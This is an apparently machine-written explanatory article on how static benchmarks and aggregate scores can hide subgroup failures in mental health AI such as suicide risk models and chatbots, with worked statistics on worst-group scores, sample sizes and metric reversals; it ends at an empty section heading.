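# Limits of static benchmark performance as a measure of safety for AI systems used in mental health care

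## Benchmarks, safety and patient groups in mental health AI

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for patients at risk of suicide, and a growing number of people talk to chatbots about their distress. Researchers and companies often judge these systems with static benchmarks, which test every system on the same fixed set of items with the same fixed scoring rule. The result is usually an aggregate score, a single number that averages results over all the items, patients or scoring dimensions of a test.

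A system can have a high aggregate score and still behave unsafely toward some patients. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a trait that may change the risk, such as a diagnosis, age, ethnicity, language or severity of illness. The worst-group score is the system's score on the subgroup where it does worst. Suppose a system handles 95 of 100 test cases well, and all five failures are among the six cases involving psychosis. Its aggregate score is 95% and its worst-group score is 17%.

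### The systems

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente all run models that predict suicide risk from medical records, according to *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*. The VA began using its model, REACH VET, in 2017. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, describe the original version as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a probability. It had 61 inputs from the medical record. Each month it scored every VA patient and listed the 0.1% with the highest scores, about 6,000 people. Suicide prevention coordinators then contacted these patients' clinicians, who reviewed treatment plans and reached out to the patients. In 2025 the VA launched REACH VET 2.0, which has 650 inputs according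 to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

With general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the patient talks to the software directly and often nobody else knows. These chatbots are large language models, programs that write text by predicting likely continuations, and *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* points out that their makers did not design them for counselling. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. After weighting to match the population, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, up from 13.1% a year earlier, when the question was worded slightly differently. Of those users, 63% had told no one. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*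 cites two larger surveys of US adults, which reported rates of use of 24% and 35%.

Other companies build chatbots specifically for mental health. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* lists Woebot and Replika as marketed for that purpose. In the United States, the legal status of these chatbots depends on what the company intends them to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition as a medical device, but companies present most commercial products as wellness apps and release them without FDA review. By November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, according to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated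 way. Much of what outsiders can learn about the safety of these chatbots therefore comes from researchers' tests.

### How a static benchmark produces a score

A benchmark item might describe a man in treatment for depression who tells his counsellor that he has begun giving away his belongings. It then asks whether the counsellor should (a) teach him a breathing exercise, (b) ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, (c) praise him for tidying up, or (d) book next month's appointment. The test's designers choose this item and several hundred others, and record (b) as the right answer to this one. A program sends each item to the system, compares the reply with the answer key, and awards one point for each match. The score is the number of points divided by the number of items, so a system with 900 matches on 1,000 items scores 90%.

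Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models on mental health*, followed this procedure with 15 models and 944 questions from a Chinese qualifying exam for counsellors. They used each model's default settings and counted only its first reply. Of the questions, 744 had one correct option and 200 had several. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, correctly answered 646 (86.8%) of the single-answer questions but only 57 (28.5%) of the multiple-answer questions. Its overall score of 74.5% (703 of 944) is much closer to the single-answer result because the exam has more questions of that type.

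Multiple-choice items test whether a system can recognise a good answer. An open question offers no options, so the system has to compose its own reply. For example, it might have to respond to a user who writes "I've been giving my things away and it's such a relief", perhaps without any hint that suicide is the subject. Marking the reply takes judgement, so testers use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer or conversation. One criterion here might be that the reply asks about suicidal thoughts. Testers often have another language model, called an automated judge, apply the rubric.

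Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, favour scoring answers against expert ratings on a numerical scale because mental health care seldom offers a single right answer. In one of their examples, a client says his thoughts are too terrible to tell anyone. Experts gave an average rating of −2.14 to a reply in which the helper says he is a trained, objective professional, and +2.14 to one that reflects the client's fear back to him. They agreed closely about the good reply and much less about the poor one, a difference that a right-or-wrong answer key would not have recorded.

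In a scripted conversation, the designers write the earlier turns in advance, the system continues from there, and a judge scores the result against a rubric. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 mental health conversations selected from 5,000 that OpenAI had published with physicians' rubrics. The weakness of a script is that the patient's lines stay the same whatever the chatbot says. For this reason, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to play a person with a given condition and situation, and scores the whole conversation. This is called a multi-turn test. Some tests combine the two designs, using a fixed set of simulated patients and a fixed rubric but letting the conversations unfold differently for each system.

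A score in any of these formats may still not reflect the quality that interests a clinician. The degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure is called construct validity. DeepSeek-R1 got 86.8% of single-answer exam questions right, but only 67.2% when Xu and colleagues asked it to tell suicidal posts from depressed ones, using about 1,500 posts from two Reddit forums, one on suicide and one on depression. Guessing would get about half right. Newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-R1, but the exam score alone could not have revealed this gap between textbook knowledge and the ability to recognize a person in danger.

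### Safety as risk

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Safety is about harm, and engineers have a settled way of thinking about harm. The international standard on risk management for medical devices, *Medical devices*, divides risk in its 2000 edition into how often harm may occur and how severe it might be. For patient groups one has to add who suffers it. A simple way to put the three together is

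R(g) = Σ p(h, g) × s(h, g)

where R(g) is the risk to group g, p is the probability that a member of the group receives harmful output h, s is how badly that output hurts such a person, and the sum runs over all harmful outputs.

Two hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions and get five wrong. One mixes up five drug names in a pharmacology quiz. In five answers, the other offers a suicidal patient a relaxation exercise, which delays help. Both score 95% for accuracy. If a clinician judges the delayed help to be 100 times as serious as a quiz error, the first system's weighted error total is 5 and the second's is 500. The factor of 100 should be debated, but an accuracy score uses a factor of one, which treats both kinds of error as equally serious.

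How harmful a response is depends on the patient as well as on the words. Advice to trust one's instincts about an unfriendly neighbour is harmless to most people but may be dangerous to someone who believes the neighbour is plotting against him. An average score also does not reflect how often each situation arises in real use, because every item has the same weight.

Some tests include potential harm in their scoring. Belli and colleagues set out to measure whether chatbots are safe, not whether they are effective as treatment, and their judge rates behaviour as best practice, as suboptimal with low potential for harm, or as having high potential for harm. The FDA also considers harm in a discussion paper published in August 2026, which would place each function of a generative AI device on two axes. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion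 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Patients may be less able than clinicians to notice an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so patient-facing software may need stricter controls.

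### Kinds of patient group

Demographic subgroups share a trait such as age, sex, ethnicity or language. Clinical subgroups share a diagnosis, a level of severity or a history, such as an earlier suicide attempt. Situational subgroups share a circumstance, such as having just left prison, having lost their housing or having no access to a clinician.

Suicide risk can differ greatly between patient groups. RAND's *Suicide Among Veterans* (2025) reports that, among US veterans with a mental health or substance use disorder, the suicide rate was 51 per 100,000 for those with post-traumatic stress disorder and 207 for those with psychoses. Yet people with psychoses made up only 6% of the suicides in this population, so a test that mirrored those deaths would include few people with psychoses. Circumstances can matter as much as diagnosis. Harris and colleagues give a rate of over 150 per 100,000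 a year for veterans involved with the criminal courts or prisons, compared with 39 for all VA patients. The original REACH VET model had no input for legal involvement.

A patient usually belongs to several subgroups. Belli and colleagues gave their simulated patients an age, a gender and a degree of financial stress, along with clinical and situational traits such as past suicidal thoughts and social isolation. They left out race because a language model asked to play a member of an ethnic group may produce a stereotype.

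### Counting errors

Four counts provide most of the information needed to assess a model that flags some people and not others. The table below uses monthly averages that Harris and colleagues calculated for the original REACH VET model from five months of 2018, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction.

| | Attempted or died by suicide within 30 days | Did neither | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
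| Flagged as high risk | 325 | 5,951 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 1,911 | 6,268,922 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 2,236 | 6,274,873 | 6,277,109 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, here 325 of 2,236, or 14.5%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 99.9%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 325 of 6,276, or 5.2%.

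The model's accuracy, the share of all patients it classified correctly, is 99.87%. A model that flagged nobody would be wrong only about the 2,236 patients and would score 99.96%. When harm is rare, a model that never flags anyone can therefore have higher accuracy than one that tries to detect harm.

The low sensitivity is partly due to the VA's choice to flag only one patient in a thousand. With a list that short, the model could not have caught everyone even if it had ranked patients well. For deaths alone, the positive predictive value could not have exceeded about 2.8%, because the list held some 6,300 people and about 180 patients died by suicide each month. The actual value was 0.05%. Harris and colleagues also distinguish the model from the programme that uses it. An earlier evaluation linked the programme to a 5% fall in the probability of a recorded suicide attempt but found no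 effect on deaths.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. If ten times as many patients had attempted or died by suicide, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would have risen from 5% to about 35%. A model can therefore have very different positive predictive values in two subgroups even if it detects cases equally well in both.

All these figures depend on where one draws the line between flagged and unflagged, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two cases have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three non-cases have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But a hospital has to draw the line somewhere,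 and even a good AUC does not show how many patients will then be wrongly flagged or missed.

The same terms apply to chatbots. A chatbot that answered every sad remark with a crisis line number would have perfect sensitivity but would be nearly useless for ordinary unhappiness. This is why a tenth of the simulated patients in Belli and colleagues' test are at no risk of suicide.

### Why researchers use benchmarks

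Dwyer and colleagues note that benchmarks are the most widely used way to assess language models. One advantage is that testers can find out how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager without putting a real teenager at risk. Human volunteers could play the part, but Belli and colleagues decided against this because role-play is expensive, hard to scale and ethically questionable. Testers can also run an automated benchmark before a model's release and again after each update.

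Rare outcomes are also hard to measure in trials with patients. At the VA's rate of about 34 suicides per 100,000 patients a year, a trial that followed 10,000 people for a year would have three or four suicides on average, far too few to tell a safer product from a more dangerous one. A benchmark, by contrast, can present hundreds of high-risk situations in an afternoon.

Fixed items also make results comparable. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on the same 200 simulated patients. Scores for how well the configurations judged and explored risk ran from 52 to 96 out of 100, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing a chatbot for a clinic. Control over the items also allows counterfactual tests, which are impossible with real patients. A tester changes one patient trait, such as age from 45 to 15, keeps everything else the same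 and compares the outputs.

Publishing a benchmark's items lets others repeat the test, but the items or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then score well from memory. Vowels and colleagues keep their working test materials private to prevent this, while Belli and colleagues publish theirs so that others can inspect and repeat the test. The FDA's discussion paper describes a possible premarket evaluation with two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation that the device performs as intended.

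## How an average score can hide a failing subgroup

When every item counts equally, an aggregate score is the average of the subgroups' scores, weighted by each subgroup's share of the items. For one subgroup and everyone else, this gives

S = p·s + (1 − p)·r

where S is the aggregate score, p is the subgroup's share of the items, s is its score and r is the score on all the other items. If 5% of a test's items concern psychosis, a system that fails every one of them and passes everything else still scores 95%. Fixing all of those failures would raise its aggregate score by only five points.

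The same equation gives the lowest subgroup score that is compatible with a given aggregate. Solving it for s gives s = (S − (1 − p)·r)/p. With S and p fixed, s is lowest when r is highest, and r cannot exceed 1. Setting r to 1 gives 1 − (1 − S)/p, and no score can be negative, so the lower limit is

s_min = max(0, 1 − (1 − S)/p)

At this limit, the subgroup contains as many of the test's failures as its size allows. The table below gives the limit for some typical values.

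| Subgroup's share of items | Aggregate score 90% | Aggregate score 95% | Aggregate score 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

A very high aggregate score limits how low a large subgroup's score can be, but it limits a small subgroup's score much less. In the worst case, all the failures fall in one subgroup. If they are spread evenly across the test, the subgroup's score equals the aggregate. The aggregate alone doesn't show which of these has happened. The same arithmetic applies to averages over scoring dimensions, which is how a chatbot in K-Bench could have a good overall score and a weaker one for handling risk.

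### When the average picks the wrong model

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two chatbots and tests both on 1,000 items, 50 of which concern psychosis.

| | Psychosis items passed (of 50) | Other items passed (of 950) | All items passed (of 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 30 (60%) | 931 (98%) | 961 (96.1%) |
| Model B | 45 (90%) | 912 (96%) | 957 (95.7%) |

Model A ranks first with 39 failures to Model B's 43, but 20 of Model A's failures are on psychosis items, compared with 5 of Model B's. If the clinic judges a failure with a psychotic patient to be even 1.3 times as harmful as another failure, Model B becomes the safer choice. Weighting the items by how often each situation arises in real use could also shift the comparison toward either model.

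Model A's overall lead of 0.4 points could also easily be chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger pool and reporting a standard error, which is the typical amount by which a score would vary from one draw to another. For a score S on a pass-or-fail test of n items, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n). This is about 0.6 points for each model's aggregate score and 0.9 points for the difference between them. The gap on psychosis is 30 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the clinic has good evidence that the models differ on psychosis but almost none that they differ overall.

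### The worst-group score

One remedy is to report the worst-group score as well as the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did this for image and text classifiers, using groups defined in advance. One model classified photographs of celebrities by hair colour, and the groups combined hair colour with gender. With standard training, the model was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time on its worst group. The rarest group, blond men, supplied 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

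The researchers then trained another version to minimise error on whichever group was doing worst, and stopped training early to keep it from memorising its examples. Average accuracy fell to 91.8%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%. Anyone comparing the two models only by average accuracy would have chosen the earlier one, which was wrong most of the time on its worst group.

To calculate a worst-group score, testers need a list of groups, a label showing which group each item belongs to, and enough items in every group. These are often missing. For example, an item that does not mention the patient's age cannot count towards the score for adolescents. Medical AI more broadly has the same problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% gave information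 on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups.

### Failing groups that nobody has labelled

A worst-group score covers only the groups that evaluators have defined. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for a labelled class that contains unlabelled subclasses that differ in ways that matter, and they studied its effects in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, which revealed that the model's sensitivity was only 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures, the ones a doctor would be most likely to want help with.

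The most worrying example concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for cases with a drain, but only 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger, than on patients whose doctors had already found the problem. In mental health, a label such as "suicidal" could similarly combine people who state their intentions with people who only hint at them.

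Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subclasses. In the first, experts write a fuller list of subclasses and label the test data with it. This revealed the weakness on subtle fractures, but it is slow and misses any subclass the experts do not think of. In the second, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way, but rare subclasses may produce too few mistakes to show one.

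The remaining option is to have an algorithm sort similar cases into clusters and then compare the clusters' error rates. In the pneumothorax images, chest drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error cluster. However, the same technique did not clearly separate the subclasses in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Bissoto and colleagues extended the clustering approach to a model that looks for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. On 22,281 test images, the model had a sensitivity of 47%. When they divided the images by recorded traits such as sex, age, race and type of image, sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60%. Across 15 clusters found by an algorithm, it ranged from 10% to 98%.

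The method accounts for part of that wider range. The algorithm used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images that the model nearly always called positive. The cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. It was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. Even so, the clusters revealed large differences that the recorded traits had not. In one cluster, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts.

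A model can also fail a subgroup by raising false alarms. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions that their model classified correctly only 5% of the time. At most 17 of the roughly 700 errors were missed cancers, and the rest were false alarms.

### How the choice of metric can reverse a comparison

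Even with labelled groups and plenty of data, a group can look better off on one metric and worse off on another. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients a Boston hospital would admit. The figures below are for the version without race as an input, tested on about 113,000 visits.

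| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share admitted (base rate) | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Sensitivity | 64.7% | 53.5% |
| Specificity | 82.9% | 88.6% |

By accuracy, the model works better for Black patients. Yet it missed 46.5% of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted, compared with 35.3% of the White patients. The reason is that accuracy is itself an average over two subgroups, the people who were admitted and the people who were not:

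accuracy = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × specificity

where b is the base rate, the share of people who are true cases. The model was much better at recognising patients who would go home than patients who would stay. More of the Black patients went home, so the model's strength counted for more in their average. If the hospital had admitted Black patients at the White rate of 43.5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model's accuracy for them would have been 73.3%, below the figure for White patients. Suicide is far rarer than hospital admission, so in studies of suicide prediction accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity.

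A model's sensitivity can also differ between groups even when its risk estimates are correct for everyone. Suppose 60% of the people a model rates at 60% risk turn out to be cases, as do 20% of those it rates at 20%, and the model flags everyone above 50%. The first group has 50 people at each level of risk, and the second has 20 people at 60% and 80 people at 20%. The model flags 30 of the 40 cases in the first group, a sensitivity of 75%, and 12 of the 28 cases in the second, or 43%. Its accuracy is 70% in the first group and 76% in the second. This is the same pattern as in the Boston data.

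Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups whose risks differ. They therefore argue that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness, and recommend stating why the groups might differ and adjusting for those differences before comparing scores. This helps identify what caused a gap and how to fix it, but it does not make the gap harmless, because a patient whom the model misses goes without help whether or not a better model was possible.

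Licoppe and colleagues also trained a version of the model that had race as an input. Overall accuracy was 76.75% for both versions, but sensitivity for Black patients fell from 53.5% to 43.2%, or about 730 more missed admissions out of 7,113. Accuracy for Black patients rose slightly because the model raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity for Hispanic patients fell similarly, from 48.9% to 38.9%. The hospital's decisions are an imperfect standard because the records show who was admitted, not who needed to be. Still, anyone comparing the two versions by overall accuracy would have concluded that adding race made no difference.

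AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for checking whether an accuracy gap between groups reflects more than a difference in base rates. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a skin cancer model and found that its accuracy differed significantly between groups but its AUC did not. They attributed the accuracy gaps mainly to base rates. However, AUC can also miss differences between groups. In the same paper, a chest X-ray model had similar AUCs for different racial groups but significantly different specificities, because the same cut-off produced a different balance of errors in each group.

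### How many items a subgroup needs

A chatbot can pass all 50 psychosis items on a test and still fail some psychotic patients. If its true failure rate is f and the items are independent, it will pass n items in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A chatbot that fails one psychotic patient in fifty would therefore have a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of a perfect score.

To find the highest failure rate, f, that is reasonably compatible with no failures on n test items, statisticians set (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 5% and solve for f. The rule of three approximates the answer as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a system has no failures on 50 items, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 6%, at 95% confidence.

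| Independent items, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 2% | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 82% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 95% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5% | 86% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 5% |

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule to set an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that nobody saw in a trial, and it can be applied separately to age and gender subgroups. Tests of chatbots are seldom large enough to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews public sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. The largest set had 2,100 prompts, and a chatbot that answered all of them safely could still have a failure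 rate of 0.14%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts, so doing so for each of ten subgroups would take about 30,000.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more testing than setting an upper limit on it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that, for a given relative precision, the number of answers testers must collect and label is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a rate one-tenth as high needs ten times as many answers. The paper proposes altering a model so that it fails more often, measuring that higher rate and using it to estimate the original one. This could greatly reduce the testing needed, but the estimate depends on extrapolating correctly from the altered model.

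Subgroups in clinical data can be far smaller than the total suggests. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from a kidney injury dataset, where a sample-size program recommended at least 511 participants for building a prediction model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. If a model made no errors on the 13 Asian patients, its true error rate for Asian patients could still be as high as 21%. Sensitivity is measured only on true cases, so the relevant numbers are even smaller. If 10 of a test's 50 psychosis items involve a patient in danger, a chatbot that recognises all 10 might still miss up to 26% of such patients.

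The usual formula for the standard error, √(S(1 − S)/n), fails when a system passes every item in a small subgroup. The pass rate S is then 1, so the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses simulations to show that error bars calculated this way are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 93% to 100% for 50 passes out of 50. It also advises analysing each part of a large benchmark separately, because having several thousand items in total does not make the estimate for a section of 50 any more precise.

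Small subgroups are still worth testing because even a few items can reveal a large failure. In the example of the two chatbots, the Wilson interval for the score on psychosis items is 46% to 72% for Model A and 79% to 96% for Model B. Fifty items are enough to show that Model A has a serious problem, but far too few to show that Model B is safe.

### Repeated runs and related items

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often run each item more than once. A chatbot that passes 50 psychosis items 20 times each has given 1,000 passing answers, but in only 50 situations. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the share of situations it handles badly is therefore about 6%, not the 0.3% obtained by counting every answer as a new item.

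Miller gives the reason in a formula. If testers run each of n items K times, the variance of the average score is

(V_items + V_runs/K)/n

where V_items is the variation in difficulty between items and V_runs is the variation between answers to the same item. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of the variance. Only new items reduce the rest.

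Repeated runs do help show whether a chatbot is reliable on a given item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, would refuse harmful requests. A single run agreed with the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, so testing each prompt once would have misclassified about one in thirteen. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on several models and found no failures for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations. A small number of prompts caused most of the failures. If failures are this concentrated, a tester whose 50 items include none of those prompts could repeat all 50 many times and learn little about the danger.

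Items that share a source raise a similar problem. A benchmark's designers might write five stories about patients with psychosis and reword each one ten times to get 50 items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

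Statisticians estimate this loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent items. In Qiu's pilot data, ρ was 0.74 for the mathematics templates. If ρ were the same for the psychosis stories, the 50 items would be equivalent to only six or seven independent ones, and a test with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 37%. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was only 0.037, which would make the 50 items equivalent to about 38 and lower that limit to about 8%. Designers can estimate ρ from a small pilot before they build the full test. In Qiu's experiment, a pilot with 15 of the original mathematics questions predicted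 the loss of precision on the other 85 almost exactly, at least in the typical case.

### Intersecting groups and multiple comparisons

Checking one trait at a time can miss a failure that affects only a combination of traits. A test might have 100 items about adolescents and 100 about psychosis, with 10 items counted in both groups because they are about adolescents with psychosis. A chatbot that fails only those 10 scores 90% for adolescents and 90% for psychosis, but zero for adolescents with psychosis.

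Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and six diagnoses make 240 combinations, so a benchmark with 1,000 items would have about four items for each. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that in a widely used dataset on the incomes of US adults, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person. Analysts tend to drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). That paper instead uses a regression model to estimate performance in all the groups together, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. An estimate for adolescents with psychosis would then draw partly on results for other adolescents and other people with psychosis. This makes the estimate steadier, but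 it could hide a failure that occurs only in adolescents with psychosis.

When results are split into many small groups, some groups will score badly by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true pass rate is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 20 items. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower. Lum and colleagues show that, because of this chance variation, common measures of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst, overstate the true differences. When they corrected for it in the income data, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did. A worst-group score from many small groups therefore tends to make a system look worse than it is.

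Statistical tests have the same problem. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, is below 5%. At that threshold, testing 20 independent groups with no real differences carries a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen's software uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.25%, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

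Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot passes 96% of items overall but only 44 of 50 on psychosis, so its failure rate there is three times as high. If its true failure rate on psychosis were 4%, it would still fail six or more of the 50 items about 1.4% of the time. That result is significant for a single test but not after correcting for 20 tests. In safety testing, overlooking a real failure may do more harm than investigating a false alarm. Testers can make real failures easier to detect by choosing a few high-risk groups before they see any results, because they then correct for fewer comparisons.

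Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing groups after seeing the results and then testing them as if they had been chosen in advance. A surprising gap is still a good reason to write more items for that group and test again. In their work on hidden subgroups, Bissoto and colleagues similarly used one set of images to define the clusters and a separate set to measure the model's performance on each cluster.

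## Subgroup gaps in suicide and depression prediction

Some of the best evidence on subgroup gaps in mental health care comes from models that predict suicide from medical records. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) describes a study by R. Yates Coley and colleagues (2021) of 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits by 1,433,543 patients in seven US health systems. Of these visits, 3,143 were followed within 90 days by the patient's suicide, for a total of 768 deaths.

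The team trained two models on visits from a random half of the patients and tested them on visits from the other half. The models were a logistic regression, like the original REACH VET model, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up interactions between inputs. The inputs included race and ethnicity, diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and answers to the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. In the table below, the counts and rates cover the whole dataset and the AUCs cover the test half.

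| Patients | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

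For the logistic regression, the 95% confidence interval was 0.815 to 0.840 for White patients, 0.598 to 0.681 for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 0.513 to 0.686 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The lower bound of the last interval is just above chance. Coley's team had expected the random forest to perform more evenly across groups, but it had much the same weaknesses.

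The gaps in sensitivity were wider. With the cut-off at the 90th percentile of risk, the logistic regression flagged 62.2% of the visits by White patients that preceded a suicide (interval 59.2% to 65.0%), 27.5% of those by patients with no recorded race or ethnicity (21.0% to 34.7%) and 10.0% of those by Black patients (0% to 23.0%). The random forest flagged 52.8%, 29.3% and 6.7%, respectively. When one of the models flagged only the riskiest 5% of visits, it identified nearly half of the suicides among White patients but about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

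The model ranked Black patients fairly well among themselves (AUC 0.775), but it missed nine in ten of their visits that were followed by suicide. The likely reason is the cut-off. Recorded suicides followed visits by Black patients only about a fifth as often as they followed visits by White patients, and the model had race as an input, so it probably gave Black patients lower scores overall. Few of them would then have reached the cut-off. A lower cut-off for Black patients would catch more of these visits but also produce more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off for American Indian patients would help much less, because the model could barely rank them by risk.

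These results rest on very few people. The test half had roughly 30 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide, so sensitivities of 10.0% and 6.7% would correspond to detecting three and two of them. Across the whole study, there were about four such visits for each person who died. If that ratio held in every group, the 30 visits came from seven or eight people, and the visits by American Indian patients in the test half came from two or three. Confidence intervals that treat one person's visits as independent would be too narrow, but the intervals for Black and White patients would have to be much wider to overlap.

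### Moving a model to another hospital

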